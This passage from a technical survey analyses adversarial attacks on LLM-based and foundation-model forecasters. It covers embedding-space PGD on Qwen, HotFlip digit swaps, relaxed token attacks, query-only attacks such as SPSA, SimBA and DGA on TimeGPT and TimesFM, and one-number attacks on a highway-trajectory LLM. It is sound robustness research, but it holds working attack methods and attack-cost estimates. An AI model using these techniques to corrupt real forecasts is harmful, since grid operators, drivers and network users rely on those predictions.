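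Take the earlier example, in which the leading digit is 1 with probability 0.52 or 9 with probability 0.48. The expected digit is 4.84. Let $z_j$ be the raw score that the model gives to digit $j$ before converting scores to probabilities. The gradient is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial z_j}=p_j\,(v_j-E)$$

so a small rise in the score for 9 raises the expected digit at a rate of 0.48 × 4.16, or about 2.0. The attacker can follow this gradient up or down without choosing a target. If the model gives the 9 a probability of only 0.001, however, the rate falls to about 0.008. The cross-entropy towards 9 behaves in the opposite way, and its gradient for the same score grows from 0.52 to 0.999 in size. PGD only uses the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does not slow it down, but an attacker who adds the two losses together should expect the cross-entropy to dominate when the model is confident.

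Computing the exact expected value for a whole number requires the probability of every possible string. Su and Lease describe two approximations: averaging several sampled answers, and scoring a grid of candidate values. The grid is more convenient for an attacker because the gradient cannot pass through sampling. Some predictors output this mean as their forecast, and the attacker's loss then measures exactly what the user will see.

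With greedy decoding, the expected value can differ from the number the model writes. Zausinger and colleagues describe a model that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8. The expected value is 4, so a loss that compares it with a target of 4 is zero, although the model would never write a 4. In training, they combine the numeric loss with cross-entropy, which penalizes such cases, and an attacker can do the same.

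The third loss is the squared error $(\hat y-y^*)^2$ at a numeric output layer, where $y^*$ is the attacker's target. The module that Su and Lease attach to a language model ends in a linear function that returns a number directly, so a single backward pass can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the token vectors. An attacker who has no particular target can differentiate $\hat y$ itself and push it up or down, which also avoids the zero gradient that squared error has at the clean forecast.

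### PGD on the token vectors

The most direct way to use the gradient is to apply PGD to the token vectors. Miljković, Gnjatović and colleagues (2026) did this to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in *An Embedding-Space Adversarial Attack against the Qwen Large Language Model*. Their prompt listed three mathematics test scores (91 for Marko, 88 for Milan and 62 for Dusan) and asked who got the best result. The attack minimized the cross-entropy loss for the target sentence "Milan got the best result", with the most weight on the first tokens.

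The model correctly named Marko before the attack and wrote the target sentence after it, although the prompt text had not changed. This is only one example, its output is a name, and Miljković and colleagues do not state the size of the budget, so it gives little idea of how far a numeric forecast would move.

Each token's vector in this model has 1,536 coordinates, so the attacker can adjust 76,800 values in a 50-token prompt. As in the linear example with 96 readings, many tiny changes to these values can add up to a large change in the prediction.

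The perturbed vectors usually correspond to no text. If the perturbation is small, replacing each vector with that of the nearest digit restores the original digits. The attack therefore requires someone to insert the altered vectors between the tokeniser and the model. Miljković and colleagues suggest that compromised software could do this, or that a dishonest operator could serve the manipulated model to users. Anyone with that much control could usually alter the forecast directly. An attacker who can only tamper with a meter cannot use this method.

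Researchers could use a gradient attack on the embedding vectors to measure how sensitive a predictor is, but the result does not bound the error that real digit changes can cause. With a small perturbation budget, the attack cannot move the vector for 7 as far as any other digit's vector, so it excludes even a change from 7 to 8. A budget large enough to reach the other digits' vectors also allows many vectors that no prompt can produce.

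### Swapping digits

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose changes to the text itself. Suppose the attacker considers replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at that position, the estimated change in the loss is

$$s=(e_b-e_a)\cdot g_i$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the vectors of the two tokens. One forward and one backward pass give $g_i$ for every position, and the attacker can then score every possible swap with simple multiplication. Testing the swaps one by one would take a forward pass for each. For changes that work together, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the best few partly altered texts, recomputes the gradient for each and extends them by another swap.

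HotFlip attacked a classifier that read news articles character by character, and it could alter up to 10% of the characters. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong topic. When success required only 50% confidence, the attack altered 4.2% of the characters on average.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that training a classifier on noise added to the vectors protects it less than training it on real changes to text. They trained one classifier on vector noise and another on HotFlip's swaps, then used HotFlip to attack both and the original. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against the original, 87% against the one trained on vector noise and 69% against the one trained on swaps.

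HotFlip changes one character at a time, but the budget in a numeric attack applies to the number as a whole. This causes a problem for the obvious adaptation, which is to allow only swaps between digits and reject any that exceed the budget.

Suppose a reading is 4.73 and the attacker may change it by up to 2%. The allowed range is 4.6354 to 4.8246, which at two decimals means 4.64 to 4.82. That leaves 18 alternatives to the original value. Changing only the last digit gives 4.70 to 4.79, which covers nine of them. Changing only the 7 gives 4.63 or 4.83 at the closest, both just outside the allowed range. Changing only the 4 moves the number by at least 1. To reach the other nine values, 4.64 to 4.69 and 4.80 to 4.82, the attacker has to change the last two digits together. Changing just one digit can lower the reading by at most 0.03, a third of the 0.09 allowed.

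A search that makes one swap at a time can miss these values even if it allows several swaps. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss, and the estimated changes in the loss are as follows.

| Change | Result | Estimated change in loss | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 0 | 4.70 | +0.12 | Yes |
| 7 → 6 | 4.63 | +0.20 | No |
| 3 → 4 | 4.74 | −0.05 | Yes |
| 7 → 6 and 3 → 4 | 4.64 | +0.15 | Yes |

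The best choice is 4.64. One route to it passes through 4.63, which exceeds the budget, and the other passes through 4.74, which lowers the loss. A greedy search therefore stops at 4.70. Beam search could find 4.64 if it checks the budget only at the end.

With only 18 alternatives per reading, it is simpler to list them all and add up the swap scores of each one's digits. For 96 such readings, there are 1,728 candidates, and one forward and backward pass provides the gradient needed to score them all. The list grows quickly with precision, since at four decimals the range for a single reading holds 1,893 values.

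These scores are estimates. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes to a vector, but a swap replaces the vector with another one. Since the vectors of neighbouring numbers are not always close together, the ranking could be quite wrong. The attacker can use the scores to make a shortlist, then run the model on each shortlisted prompt to measure the actual effect. Changing all 96 readings at once from a single gradient would also be risky, for the same reason that one large FGSM step can fail where PGD succeeds.

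The tokeniser determines which values are easy to reach. The analysis above applies directly to Llama 2, which uses single-digit tokens. In Llama 3, 73 is one token, so a single swap can turn 4.73 into any value within the 2% budget, from 4.64 to 4.82. A single swap is not enough when the digit before the decimal point also has to change. With the same budget, 4.98 can rise to 5.07, but only if the attacker replaces both the 4 and the 98.

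Some small changes to a number also add a digit, as when 9.99 becomes 10.01. HotFlip can handle this by treating an insertion as a series of swaps that shift the later characters to the right, though Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it only on text.

### Relaxing the choice of digits

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, avoid choosing tokens until the end. They feed the model a weighted mixture of token vectors at each position:

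$$e_i=\sum_j \pi_{ij}\,e(j),\qquad \sum_j\pi_{ij}=1$$

For the last digit of 4.73, the mixture might be 60% of the vector for 3 and 40% of the vector for 9. The weights $\pi_{ij}$ can vary smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust them. Random noise in the weights and a temperature setting push each trial mixture towards a single token, which keeps the inputs close to ones that real text could produce. After 100 steps, Guo and colleagues treat the weights as probabilities, draw up to 100 real texts from them and test each on the model.

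The attack reduced the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5% and took about 20 seconds per text. Texts drawn from an attack computed on GPT-2 reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 95.1% to 8.8%, so the attacker did not need BERT's weights.

Digits make some parts of this method easier. Guo and colleagues list the number of weights as a drawback, because the method needs one for every vocabulary entry at every position. For 96 two-digit readings (192 digits) and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that would be 9.6 million weights. If the attacker allows only digits, the number falls to 1,920. Guo and colleagues also had to add loss terms to keep the text fluent and its meaning similar, and a numeric budget can replace both.

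A sampled sequence of tokens may also change when it is written out as text and tokenised again. Guo and colleagues give the example of "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", a word the tokeniser splits into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens. It cannot happen within a number if the tokeniser always uses one token per digit.

The method draws each position independently, so it can produce numbers outside the budget. Suppose the attack favours both 4.79 and 4.82. It will give weight to 7 and 8 in the first decimal place and to 9 and 2 in the second. Independent draws can then also produce 4.72 and 4.89, and 4.89 is outside the budget. The attacker can discard such draws, or give each of the 19 allowed values (including the original) a single weight that controls all its digits. The method can only replace tokens, so it cannot turn 9.99 into 10.01.

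HotFlip and this method worked very well on text classifiers, but that is weak evidence that they would work on numeric predictors. An attacker can replace a word with thousands of others but a digit with only nine, most of which change the number by more than a tight perturbation budget allows. An attack on a classifier also succeeds as soon as the label changes, whereas an attack on a forecaster may change its answer only slightly.

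### Models with a numeric input layer

All these complications come from writing the numbers as text. When a model has a learned numeric input layer, the gradient continues past the vectors to the readings themselves. The simplest case is xVal, an encoding that Zausinger and colleagues compare with their own method. It represents every number with the same learned vector $u$, multiplied by the number's value $x$. The gradient for the value is then a single product:

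$$e=x\,u\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=u\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

If the attacker learns from this that the loss rises with $x$, they can change 4.73 to 4.8246, the largest value the budget allows, without searching over digits. FGSM and PGD work exactly as they do on a conventional neural network. If the data feed carries only two decimals, the attacker can then round to 4.82, which weakens the attack only slightly.

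The design of the layer can still limit the attack. Zausinger and colleagues note that xVal can only distinguish numbers between about −5 and 5, because a later normalisation step makes the vectors of numbers outside that range very similar. For those numbers, a small change in the value should have little effect on the prediction, but the model would also be less accurate.

Time-LLM's patch layer also passes the gradient to the readings, but the summary statistics in its text prompt do not. The attacker can update those statistics after each PGD step, but the gradient does not include their effect. Chronos's binning also blocks the gradient, but each value is a single token, so an attacker can move a reading to any bin within the budget with one HotFlip swap.

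### White-box tests on TimesFM

Published white-box attacks on numbers written as text seem to be very rare. The attack on Qwen comes close, but Qwen's output was a name. The available measurements come from models that take numbers directly.

In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran three white-box attacks on TimesFM, mainly to test a detector. The model predicted 48 hours of electricity consumption in northern Illinois from the previous 256. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps and usually differs from PGD only in lacking a random start. For comparison, they included DGA, the query-only attack that Liu, Jiang and colleagues developed for forecasters.

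| Attack | Needs | MAE | Growth in MAE | MSE | Growth in MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.257 | – | 0.182 | – |
| DGA | Queries only | 0.425 | 65% | 0.330 | 81% |
| FGSM | Weights | 0.534 | 108% | 0.454 | 149% |
| BIM | Weights | 0.651 | 153% | 0.628 | 245% |
| PGD | Weights | 0.665 | 159% | 0.673 | 270% |

Access to the weights made a large difference. DGA, the query-only attack, increased MAE by about 40% as much as PGD did. Taking several steps also helped, since BIM did much more damage than FGSM. PGD did only slightly more than BIM. Part of the gap between DGA and the white-box attacks may come from their targets. The white-box attacks all aimed for a forecast of 0, whereas Liu and colleagues designed DGA to steer forecasts towards random noise.

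Ma and colleagues set the perturbation scale to 0.2 but do not define its unit. They report that the forecast explained 77.4% of the variation in the true values (R²) before the attack. Together with the MSE of 0.182, this implies a variance of about 0.8, so they had almost certainly rescaled the data to a standard deviation near 1. If the scale of 0.2 is in the same units, the attack could change each reading by about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is fairly large, and without a noise control we can't tell how much of the damage random changes of this size would have caused.

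The same calculation suggests that the choice of target limited the damage. In rescaled data, 0 is probably close to the average load, and a forecast that stayed at the average would have an MSE of about 0.8. PGD raised the MSE to 0.673, most of the way to that level. An attacker who aimed for a value far above or below the average could probably have caused a larger error with the same budget.

The paper says it is the first to run these attacks on time-series LLMs, although Zhang and colleagues also used PGD on time-series foundation models in 2025. Researchers still usually assume that the attacker can only query the model. *Detect, Repair and Audit*, from November 2026, assumes an attacker who cannot see the model's parameters or gradients, even though two of its three forecasters, TimesFM and Time-LLM, are publicly available.

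### The Port-LLM case

Bui, Trinh and Kim (2025), in *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G*, attacked Port-LLM, a language model adapted for wireless communication. A fluid antenna can switch its active position among many locations, called ports, to get a better signal, and Port-LLM predicts the right port from measurements of the radio channel. The attacker used gradients to perturb these measurements and adjusted the perturbations over time by observing the model's loss.

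The unattacked model settled at an accuracy of about 95%. The attack had no clear effect early in training, when the accuracy of both the attacked and the unattacked model fluctuated. After training converged, the attacked model's accuracy fell further with each round of attack. Bui and colleagues show the decline in a graph but give neither a figure for the attacked accuracy nor a perturbation budget, so readers cannot calculate the error growth or compare it with the TimesFM results. Predicting a neighbouring port also lowers accuracy as much as predicting a distant one. Bui and colleagues do not explain how the measurements enter the model, so the result provides little evidence about numbers written as text.

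The proposed adaptive evolutionary defence develops attacks and defences together. One component generates possible defences, and another tests them against simulated attacks, including gradient-based ones. To save computation, small surrogate models screen the candidates, and only the best are tested on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. A third component deploys the winning defence in stages and returns to an earlier one if accuracy gets too close to a set minimum. The aim is to keep accuracy above that minimum under any attack, without trying to stop every attack.

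With the defence, Port-LLM took longer to train, but its accuracy then stayed stable under attack. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that the constant simulation and retraining could require more computing power than devices at the edge of a network have. They compare the approach with simpler defences only in general terms, so their experiment doesn't show whether ordinary adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, would have worked as well with less computation.

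## Estimating the gradient from queries to a forecasting model

Nixtla sells forecasts from its TimeGPT model through an online service but does not release the model's weights. An attacker therefore has to estimate the gradient from queries. Each query takes time and usually costs money, so the main question about any query-only attack is how much the attacker learns from each query.

### Changing one reading at a time

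The simplest estimate is a finite difference. The attacker changes one reading by a small amount $\mu$, queries the model again and divides the change in the loss by $\mu$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+\mu u_i)-L(x)}{\mu}$$

Here $u_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. In the four-reading forecaster from the first section, raising the first reading from 50 to 50.1 MW raises the forecast from 51.80 to 51.86 MW. Dividing 0.06 by 0.1 gives 0.6, the weight of that reading.

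A one-sided difference requires one query per reading plus one for the unaltered input, or 97 queries for 96 readings. A two-sided difference subtracts the loss at $x-\mu u_i$ from the loss at $x+\mu u_i$ and divides by $2\mu$. It is more accurate when the loss is curved, but it requires 192 queries.

PGD needs a new gradient at every step, and Zhang and colleagues ran it for 300 steps on models whose weights they had. Estimating those gradients with one-sided differences would take 29,100 queries for an input of 96 readings. Ma and colleagues subscribed to a TimeGPT plan that allows 10,000 calls a month for $99, and at that rate the attack would cost about $290 for a single forecast. If a new reading arrives every hour, the attacker would also have to send about eight queries a second to finish before the next one.

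Predictors that read numbers as text are harder to probe, because the attacker learns nothing from a change that rounding removes. In the LLMTime example, only a change of at least 0.53 MW is certain to alter the text.

Sampling also adds noise. Suppose repeated forecasts from the same input have a standard deviation of 0.3 MW, and a reading has a weight of 0.05. Raising that reading by 1 MW moves the forecast by 0.05 MW, but the difference between two noisy forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.42 MW. The attacker would have to average about 70 comparisons just to reduce the noise to the size of the effect.

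### Changing all the readings at once

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes every reading in the same query. The attacker draws a random probe $\theta$, with one small value for each reading, and computes

$$g_i=\frac{L(x+\theta)-L(x-\theta)}{2\theta_i}$$

This takes two queries however many readings there are. For a linear predictor whose output is the loss, with every $\theta_i$ equal to plus or minus $\mu$, the estimate works out as

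$$g_i=w_i+\sum_{j\ne i}w_j\frac{\theta_j}{\theta_i}$$

The sum is the contribution of all the other readings. Each of its terms is as likely to be positive as negative, so the average estimate over many probes approaches the true weight. But a single estimate is inaccurate. With 96 weights of size 0.05, the sum is typically about 0.49, ten times the weight the attacker is estimating.

Random probes work better when forecasts are noisy. Randomly raising or lowering each of the 96 readings by 1 MW typically moves the forecast by about 0.5 MW, ten times as much as changing one reading, so the effect is easier to see above the sampling noise. Each query also gives some information about all 96 weights.

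### ZOO and SimBA

Zhang and colleagues tested two query-only attacks on time-series foundation models. The first, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), estimates the gradient with finite differences, one reading at a time, and then updates the input as PGD does. The second passes the estimates to Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size for each reading. The printed formula divides a one-sided difference by $2\mu$ rather than $\mu$, which halves every estimate. This does not affect a sign step, because each estimate keeps its sign.

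ZOO was the weakest attack tested, but it was limited to 500 queries. Each input had 128 readings, so a full one-sided gradient takes 129 queries and the limit allows only three gradients. PGD had 300 steps of the same nominal size, 0.05. If the steps and budgets use the same units, three steps can move a reading by at most 0.15, which is less than the smallest budget, 0.25. When only a quarter of the readings could change, the limit allowed 15 gradients. ZOO's poor result may therefore be due more to the query limit than to the method.

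SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, perturbs the input by trial and error instead of estimating a gradient. The attacker picks a direction at random from a fixed list, takes a step of size $\alpha$ along it and keeps the change if the loss improves. Otherwise, the attacker tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, leaves the input unchanged and moves on to the next direction.

Suppose an attacker uses SimBA on the four-reading forecaster, with steps of 1 MW, to move the forecast as far as possible from its clean value of 51.8 MW. Raising the first reading gives 52.4, so the attacker keeps the change. Raising the second reduces the forecast to 52.1, but lowering it gives 52.7. Raising the third gives 53.2, and raising the fourth gives 53.4, the largest shift the budget allows. The attack takes six queries, including the one for the clean forecast.

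A direction can change several readings at once. Zhang and colleagues also tried smooth waves across the whole input and wavelets, which are short ripples at a particular place in the series, and found that wavelets did the most damage.

Whether SimBA or PGD does more damage depends on the model. On TimesFM with electricity data, PGD raised the error by 27 times its clean value, averaged over the budgets, and SimBA by about 1.5 times. On TimeMoE, SimBA did more damage than PGD on all eight datasets. TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its subnetworks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this disrupts the gradient. SimBA also works on Chronos, whose binning blocks the gradient. A model that resists PGD may still be vulnerable to an attacker who tries changes and keeps those that increase the error.

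### Directional Gradient Approximation

Liu and colleagues designed Directional Gradient Approximation (DGA) for language-model forecasters. They start from an untargeted attack, which uses SPSA to push the forecast away from its clean value. They consider a targeted attack more effective for forecasting because a target gives the search a specific direction.

The arithmetic of SPSA suggests another reason to use a target other than the clean forecast. With a linear predictor, adding $\theta$ and subtracting $\theta$ move the forecast equally far from its clean value, in opposite directions. If the loss is the distance from the clean forecast, it is the same in both cases, and the estimated gradient is zero. A different target makes the two losses unequal, so the estimate is no longer zero.

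DGA therefore aims at a target series $\mathcal Y$ made of Gaussian white noise, meaning independent draws from a normal distribution. It has five steps:

1. Query the model with the clean input and record the forecast $f(X)$.
2. Draw the random target $\mathcal Y$.
3. Draw a small random probe $\theta$, add it to the input and query the model again.
4. Compute how much the probe changed the distance to the target, and divide by the probe:

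$$g=\frac{\mathcal L\big(\mathcal Y-f(X+\theta)\big)-\mathcal L\big(\mathcal Y-f(X)\big)}{\theta}$$

5. Move every reading by the full budget: $X'=X+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$.

Liu and colleagues' code for TimeGPT draws each value of the probe uniformly at random between minus half and plus half the budget (2% of the dataset's mean). It computes the distance as the sum of the absolute differences between forecast and target. The attack makes two queries, which together cost about two cents at the price above.

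### What the formula can return

The top of the fraction in step 4 is a single number, because the loss condenses the whole forecast into one distance. Call it $c$. The estimate for each reading is then $c/\theta_i$, and its sign is

$$\operatorname{sign}(g_i)=\operatorname{sign}(c)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\theta_i)$$

The final step can only follow the probe's sign pattern or its exact opposite, and the two queries determine which. SPSA with a single probe has the same limitation, but SPSA usually averages many probes or repeats the process, while DGA stops after one probe.

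The plus sign in step 5 is also puzzling, because Liu and colleagues set out to minimise the distance to the target, which requires subtracting the gradient. If the probe brings the forecast closer to the target, $c$ is negative, and adding $\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(g)$ moves every reading opposite to the probe. This should take the forecast away from the target.

The four-reading forecaster shows both effects with a target of 54 MW, a budget of 1 MW and a probe of +0.4, +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3 MW.

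| Input | Readings | Forecast | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50, 48, 52, 51 | 51.80 | 2.20 |
| With the probe | 50.4, 48.2, 52.1, 50.7 | 51.97 | 2.03 |
| DGA step as printed (plus) | 49, 47, 51, 52 | 51.20 | 2.80 |
| DGA step with a minus | 51, 49, 53, 50 | 52.40 | 1.60 |
| Best within the budget | 51, 47, 53, 52 | 53.40 | 0.60 |

The probe reduced the distance by 0.17, and dividing this change by each reading's probe gives estimates of −0.425, −0.85, −1.7 and +0.57. The third is the largest in magnitude only because that reading's probe was the smallest. With the minus sign, the attack shifts the second and fourth readings in the wrong direction and reduces the distance by 0.6 MW out of a possible 1.6 MW. With the printed plus sign, it moves the forecast away from the target.

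The March 2025 version of Liu and colleagues' paper and their TimeGPT code contain the same division and plus sign, so a simple misprint is unlikely. This interpretation is based on the formula and the code, and the experiments may have been run differently. Liu and colleagues report that the attacked forecasts came to resemble a normal distribution, as one would expect if the attack had moved them towards the target. The plus sign may make little difference to the damage, because the target is random and moving forecasts away from it can also increase their error.

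### How far a random pattern moves a linear forecast

The restriction to one pattern matters more. Take the earlier forecaster with 96 weights of equal size, 0.05, where the best attack with a budget of 1 MW moves the forecast by 4.8 MW. Under a random pattern of signs, most of the changes cancel. For $n$ equal weights, the average shift as a share of the largest possible one is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

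For 96 readings this is 8%, or 0.39 MW. Only about one pattern in fifty achieves at least a quarter of the maximum. Whether the weights are all positive or have mixed signs makes no difference, because the pattern is random relative to them.

DGA does slightly worse than this at moving the forecast in a chosen direction, even with the sign corrected, because the probe changes the readings by different amounts while the final step changes them all by the same amount. In this linear example, about one time in six, the final step moves the forecast in the opposite direction to the one the probe indicated. The probe is even less informative with text input. With a 1 MW budget and LLMTime's rounding in the earlier example, it leaves the digits of about half the readings unchanged.

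More queries would help the attacker a lot. The table gives approximate results for the same linear forecaster, without sampling noise, when the attacker aims at a distant target and uses the correct sign.

| Method | Queries | Share of the largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| One random probe | 2 | 8% |
| Average of 10 random probes | 11 | 25% |
| Average of 96 random probes | 97 | 68% |
| Finite differences, one reading at a time | 97 | 100% |
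| SimBA, one reading at a time | about 145 | 100% |

The random probes in the table have values of equal size. Using eleven queries produces three times the effect of DGA's two queries and would cost only about 11 cents on TimeGPT.

Equal weights are the worst case for a random pattern. If only ten readings had any influence, and all ten had the same influence, a random pattern's average effect would be 25% of the maximum. With one influential reading, it would be 100%. Real forecasters probably lie between these cases. Zhang and colleagues used gradients to locate the most sensitive positions in the input and found that they cluster near its end, just before the forecast begins. Real models are also nonlinear, so a pattern could do more damage than its linear effect suggests. In Ma and colleagues' tests on TimesFM, DGA did about 40% as much damage as PGD, a much smaller gap than the linear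 calculation implies.

On a linear model, the printed attack should do about as much damage as noise of the same strength, because its random pattern of signs is itself a kind of random noise. But Liu and colleagues report much more damage from DGA than from Gaussian noise of the same intensity. Nonlinearity might explain the difference, since DGA moves every reading by exactly the full budget while Gaussian noise moves some only slightly and others a lot. Another possible explanation is that the code differs from the published formula. A better control would apply random patterns of signs at the full budget without any queries, which would show whether DGA's two queries add to the damage.

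Either way, DGA is a fairly easy test for a model to pass, but researchers still use it to evaluate defences. For example, *Detect, Repair and Audit* (November 2026) tests its detector on DGA and on GenIAS, a generator of realistic anomalies that was not originally designed as an attack.

### Changing only a few readings

DGA alters every reading, which requires control of the whole input history. Two of its developers propose a more practical attack. Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting*, limit the number of time steps the attacker may change. If $\rho$ is the perturbation, the constraint is

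$$\|\rho\|_0\le k$$

where the left side counts the readings that change. The attacker now has to decide which readings to alter as well as how to alter them. There are about 1.3 trillion ways to choose nine readings out of 96, so testing them all is out of the question.

Liu and Jiang base their search on Subspace Pursuit, a signal processing method for representing a signal with a few components. In its general form, the method keeps a shortlist of $k$ positions, adds the $k$ most promising positions outside it, recalculates the best values for the combined list and then keeps only the $k$ largest. It repeats these steps until the result stops improving. The method can drop a poor early choice, unlike a search that adds one position at a time and never removes any.

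The attack was tested on TimeGPT, Time-LLM and LLMTime (using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA and Mistral). Changing 10% of the input significantly reduced forecasting accuracy across several datasets.

This is less surprising if the comparison is with DGA. In the linear example, changing nine well-chosen readings by 1 MW each moves the forecast by 0.45 MW, slightly more than the 0.39 MW from changing all 96 in a random pattern. If the last few readings have the largest weights, an attacker who picks those does better still. Zhang and colleagues use this shortcut when they limit the number of changes, and by default alter only the end of the input. This shortcut may work less well on some models. Moirai, for example, was consistently sensitive at particular positions, which Zhang and colleagues think may be due to how it divides the input into patches.

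Ma and colleagues tested a sparse attack on TimesFM, using the same electricity data as in their white-box tests. The attack changed 40% of the readings and raised MAE from 0.257 to 0.403, an increase of 57%, compared with 65% for DGA on the full input. They made the two attacks similar in strength to compare how well their detector caught each one. In this test, an attacker could leave 60% of the readings untouched and still do nearly as much damage as DGA, but the result does not show how quickly the damage falls as the share of changed readings shrinks towards 10%.

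An attacker who expects to strike many times can reduce the queries needed per attack by training a model to generate the perturbations. *Learn from Adversarial Examples* (2025) trains such a model to imitate the perturbations found by nVITA, another query-only attack that changes just a few values in a series. The trained model produces similar perturbations for new inputs with far fewer queries to the forecaster, and they do comparable damage. Its perturbations also worked against other forecasters. Fewer queries make the attack cheaper and harder for the forecasting service to notice.

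## Attacks on numbers written into prompts: vehicle trajectories and network traffic

Few published attacks change numbers that a language model reads as text. Wang and Liu do this to a model that predicts vehicle positions, but without using gradients. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) uses gradients estimated on a different model, but the attacked models answer with a class such as "normal" or "probe". The experiment therefore shows how language models react to perturbed numbers in a prompt, but does not measure how far a predicted number would move.

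### One changed number in a highway scene

Wang and Liu attack a version of LC-LLM, a Llama 2 model that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned on drone recordings of German highways. The prompt contains a vehicle's speed, acceleration and recent positions, plus the speed and distance of the nearest vehicle in up to eight directions. The model writes whether the vehicle will stay in its lane or change lanes to the left or right, then gives its predicted position one, two, three and four seconds ahead.

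In one example, the vehicle is travelling at 78.52 km/h in the rightmost lane. In the lane to its left, one car is 103 m ahead at 85.43 km/h and another is 60 m behind at 91.84 km/h. The model predicts that the vehicle will change to the left lane and that after four seconds it will be 89.56 m further on and 1.61 m to the left.

The attacker may change one number about one neighbouring vehicle by up to 10%. Speeds have two decimals, so 85.43 km/h can become any of 1,708 other values between 76.89 and 93.97. Distances are in whole metres, so 103 m has only 20 alternatives, from 93 to 113, and 13 m has only two, 12 and 14.

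To choose the change, Wang and Liu use differential evolution, a search that improves a small set of candidates by combining them. Each candidate $x$ consists of two numbers: which feature to change, and by how much. The search starts with five random candidates. To challenge one of them, it picks three others, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_a+0.5\,(x_b-x_c)$$

Suppose the front car's speed is feature 1, its distance is feature 2 and the rear car's speed is feature 3. If $x_a$ is (1, +6%), $x_b$ is (3, +2%) and $x_c$ is (1, −4%), the new candidate is (2, +9%), which raises the distance from 103 to 112 m. Each of its two numbers then replaces the corresponding number in the old candidate with probability 0.9, and at least one always does. The attacker puts the changed value in the prompt, runs the model and keeps the new candidate only if the prediction error is larger.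 The search runs for at most ten rounds.

This arithmetic makes sense for the size of the change but not for the choice of feature. The features are numbered arbitrarily, so feature 2 isn't between features 1 and 3 in any useful sense, and the search picks features more or less at random.

The search is also small, testing at most 55 prompts per scene. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks*, the 2017 work that it adapts, used 400 candidates for up to 100 rounds, or about 40,000 queries. The example scene has about 3,600 allowed changes to its neighbours' speeds and distances. An attacker with the model's weights could use the digit-swap scores described earlier to estimate the effect of nearly all of them from one forward and one backward pass. Changing one number can therefore probably do more damage than the published results show.

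### How much the predicted position moved

Wang and Liu tested 1,000 scenes. The position errors in the table are for the fourth second, and the F1 score measures how well the model predicts lane changes, with 100 being perfect.

| Model and attack | Clean RMSE (m) | Attacked RMSE (m) | Growth | F1, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B model, 10% budget | 0.70 | 0.90 | 29% | 92 → 81 |
| 13B model, random change (noise control) | 0.70 | 0.66 | −6% | 92 → 91 |
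| 13B model, 30% budget | 0.70 | 1.13 | 61% | 92 → 72 |
| 13B model, fine-tuning stopped early | 0.71 | 0.75 | 6% | 90 → 84 |
| 13B model with written reasoning | 0.69 | 0.77 | 12% | 95 → 88 |
| 7B model | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1% | 87 → 80 |

Wang and Liu report the growth in the first result as 19% in their text but 29% in their table. The table is correct for an increase from 0.70 to 0.90. Each RMSE is the average of a sideways error and a forward error. Combining the two errors with the Pythagorean theorem gives a distance of about 1.00 m before the attack and 1.27 m after it.

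The attack mainly increased the sideways error, which rose from 0.62 to 0.93 m, while the forward error rose from 0.78 to 0.86 m. One second ahead, neither error changed. This pattern would be expected if the attack sometimes made the model predict the wrong manoeuvre. The model writes the manoeuvre before the positions, so a wrong choice can affect every digit that follows, much like the nearly tied first digit in the earlier example. If a wrong manoeuvre puts the predicted position 2.5 m off to the side, about 80 such scenes out of 1,000 would account for the whole increase in sideways error.

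The 7B model doesn't fit this explanation well, however. Its F1 score fell by seven points under attack, but its sideways error improved slightly, from 0.94 to 0.91 m.

The noise control supports the main result but also shows how imprecise the measurements are. A random change reduced the forward error from 0.78 to 0.66 m, a larger shift than the attack caused. Random noise should not improve forecasts, so a difference of about 0.1 m may be due to chance. The 0.31 m increase in sideways error is well above that. The increases in average error for the early-stopped model, the model with written reasoning and the 7B model are all below 0.1 m, so their ranking is unreliable.

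The control also appears to use a single random change per scene, while the attack keeps the worst of up to 55. A fairer control would keep the worst of 55 random changes. Because the attack chooses only two numbers, random search might do about as well as differential evolution.

Wang and Liu see a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the larger and longer-trained model lost the most accuracy under attack. But the 13B and 7B models had nearly the same error under attack (0.90 and 0.89 m). The 7B model's error rose less because it was already higher before the attack. The early-stopped model is better evidence for a trade-off, because its clean error was almost the same as the fully trained model's, but its error under attack was 0.15 m lower.

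They suggest that written reasoning helps because it spreads the model's attention over several features. Peng and colleagues' description of the training data for that reasoning gives one reason to doubt this. In that data, the lane ahead is labelled "free" if the vehicle in front is faster than the predicted vehicle, and "blocked" if it is slower. In the example, lowering the front car's speed by 10%, from 85.43 to 76.89 km/h, changes the label from "free" to "blocked" because the predicted vehicle is travelling at 78.52 km/h. An attacker could target this kind of threshold. In the model without written reasoning, the speeds of the vehicles in front were already among the features attacked most often.

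### Limits of the trajectory result

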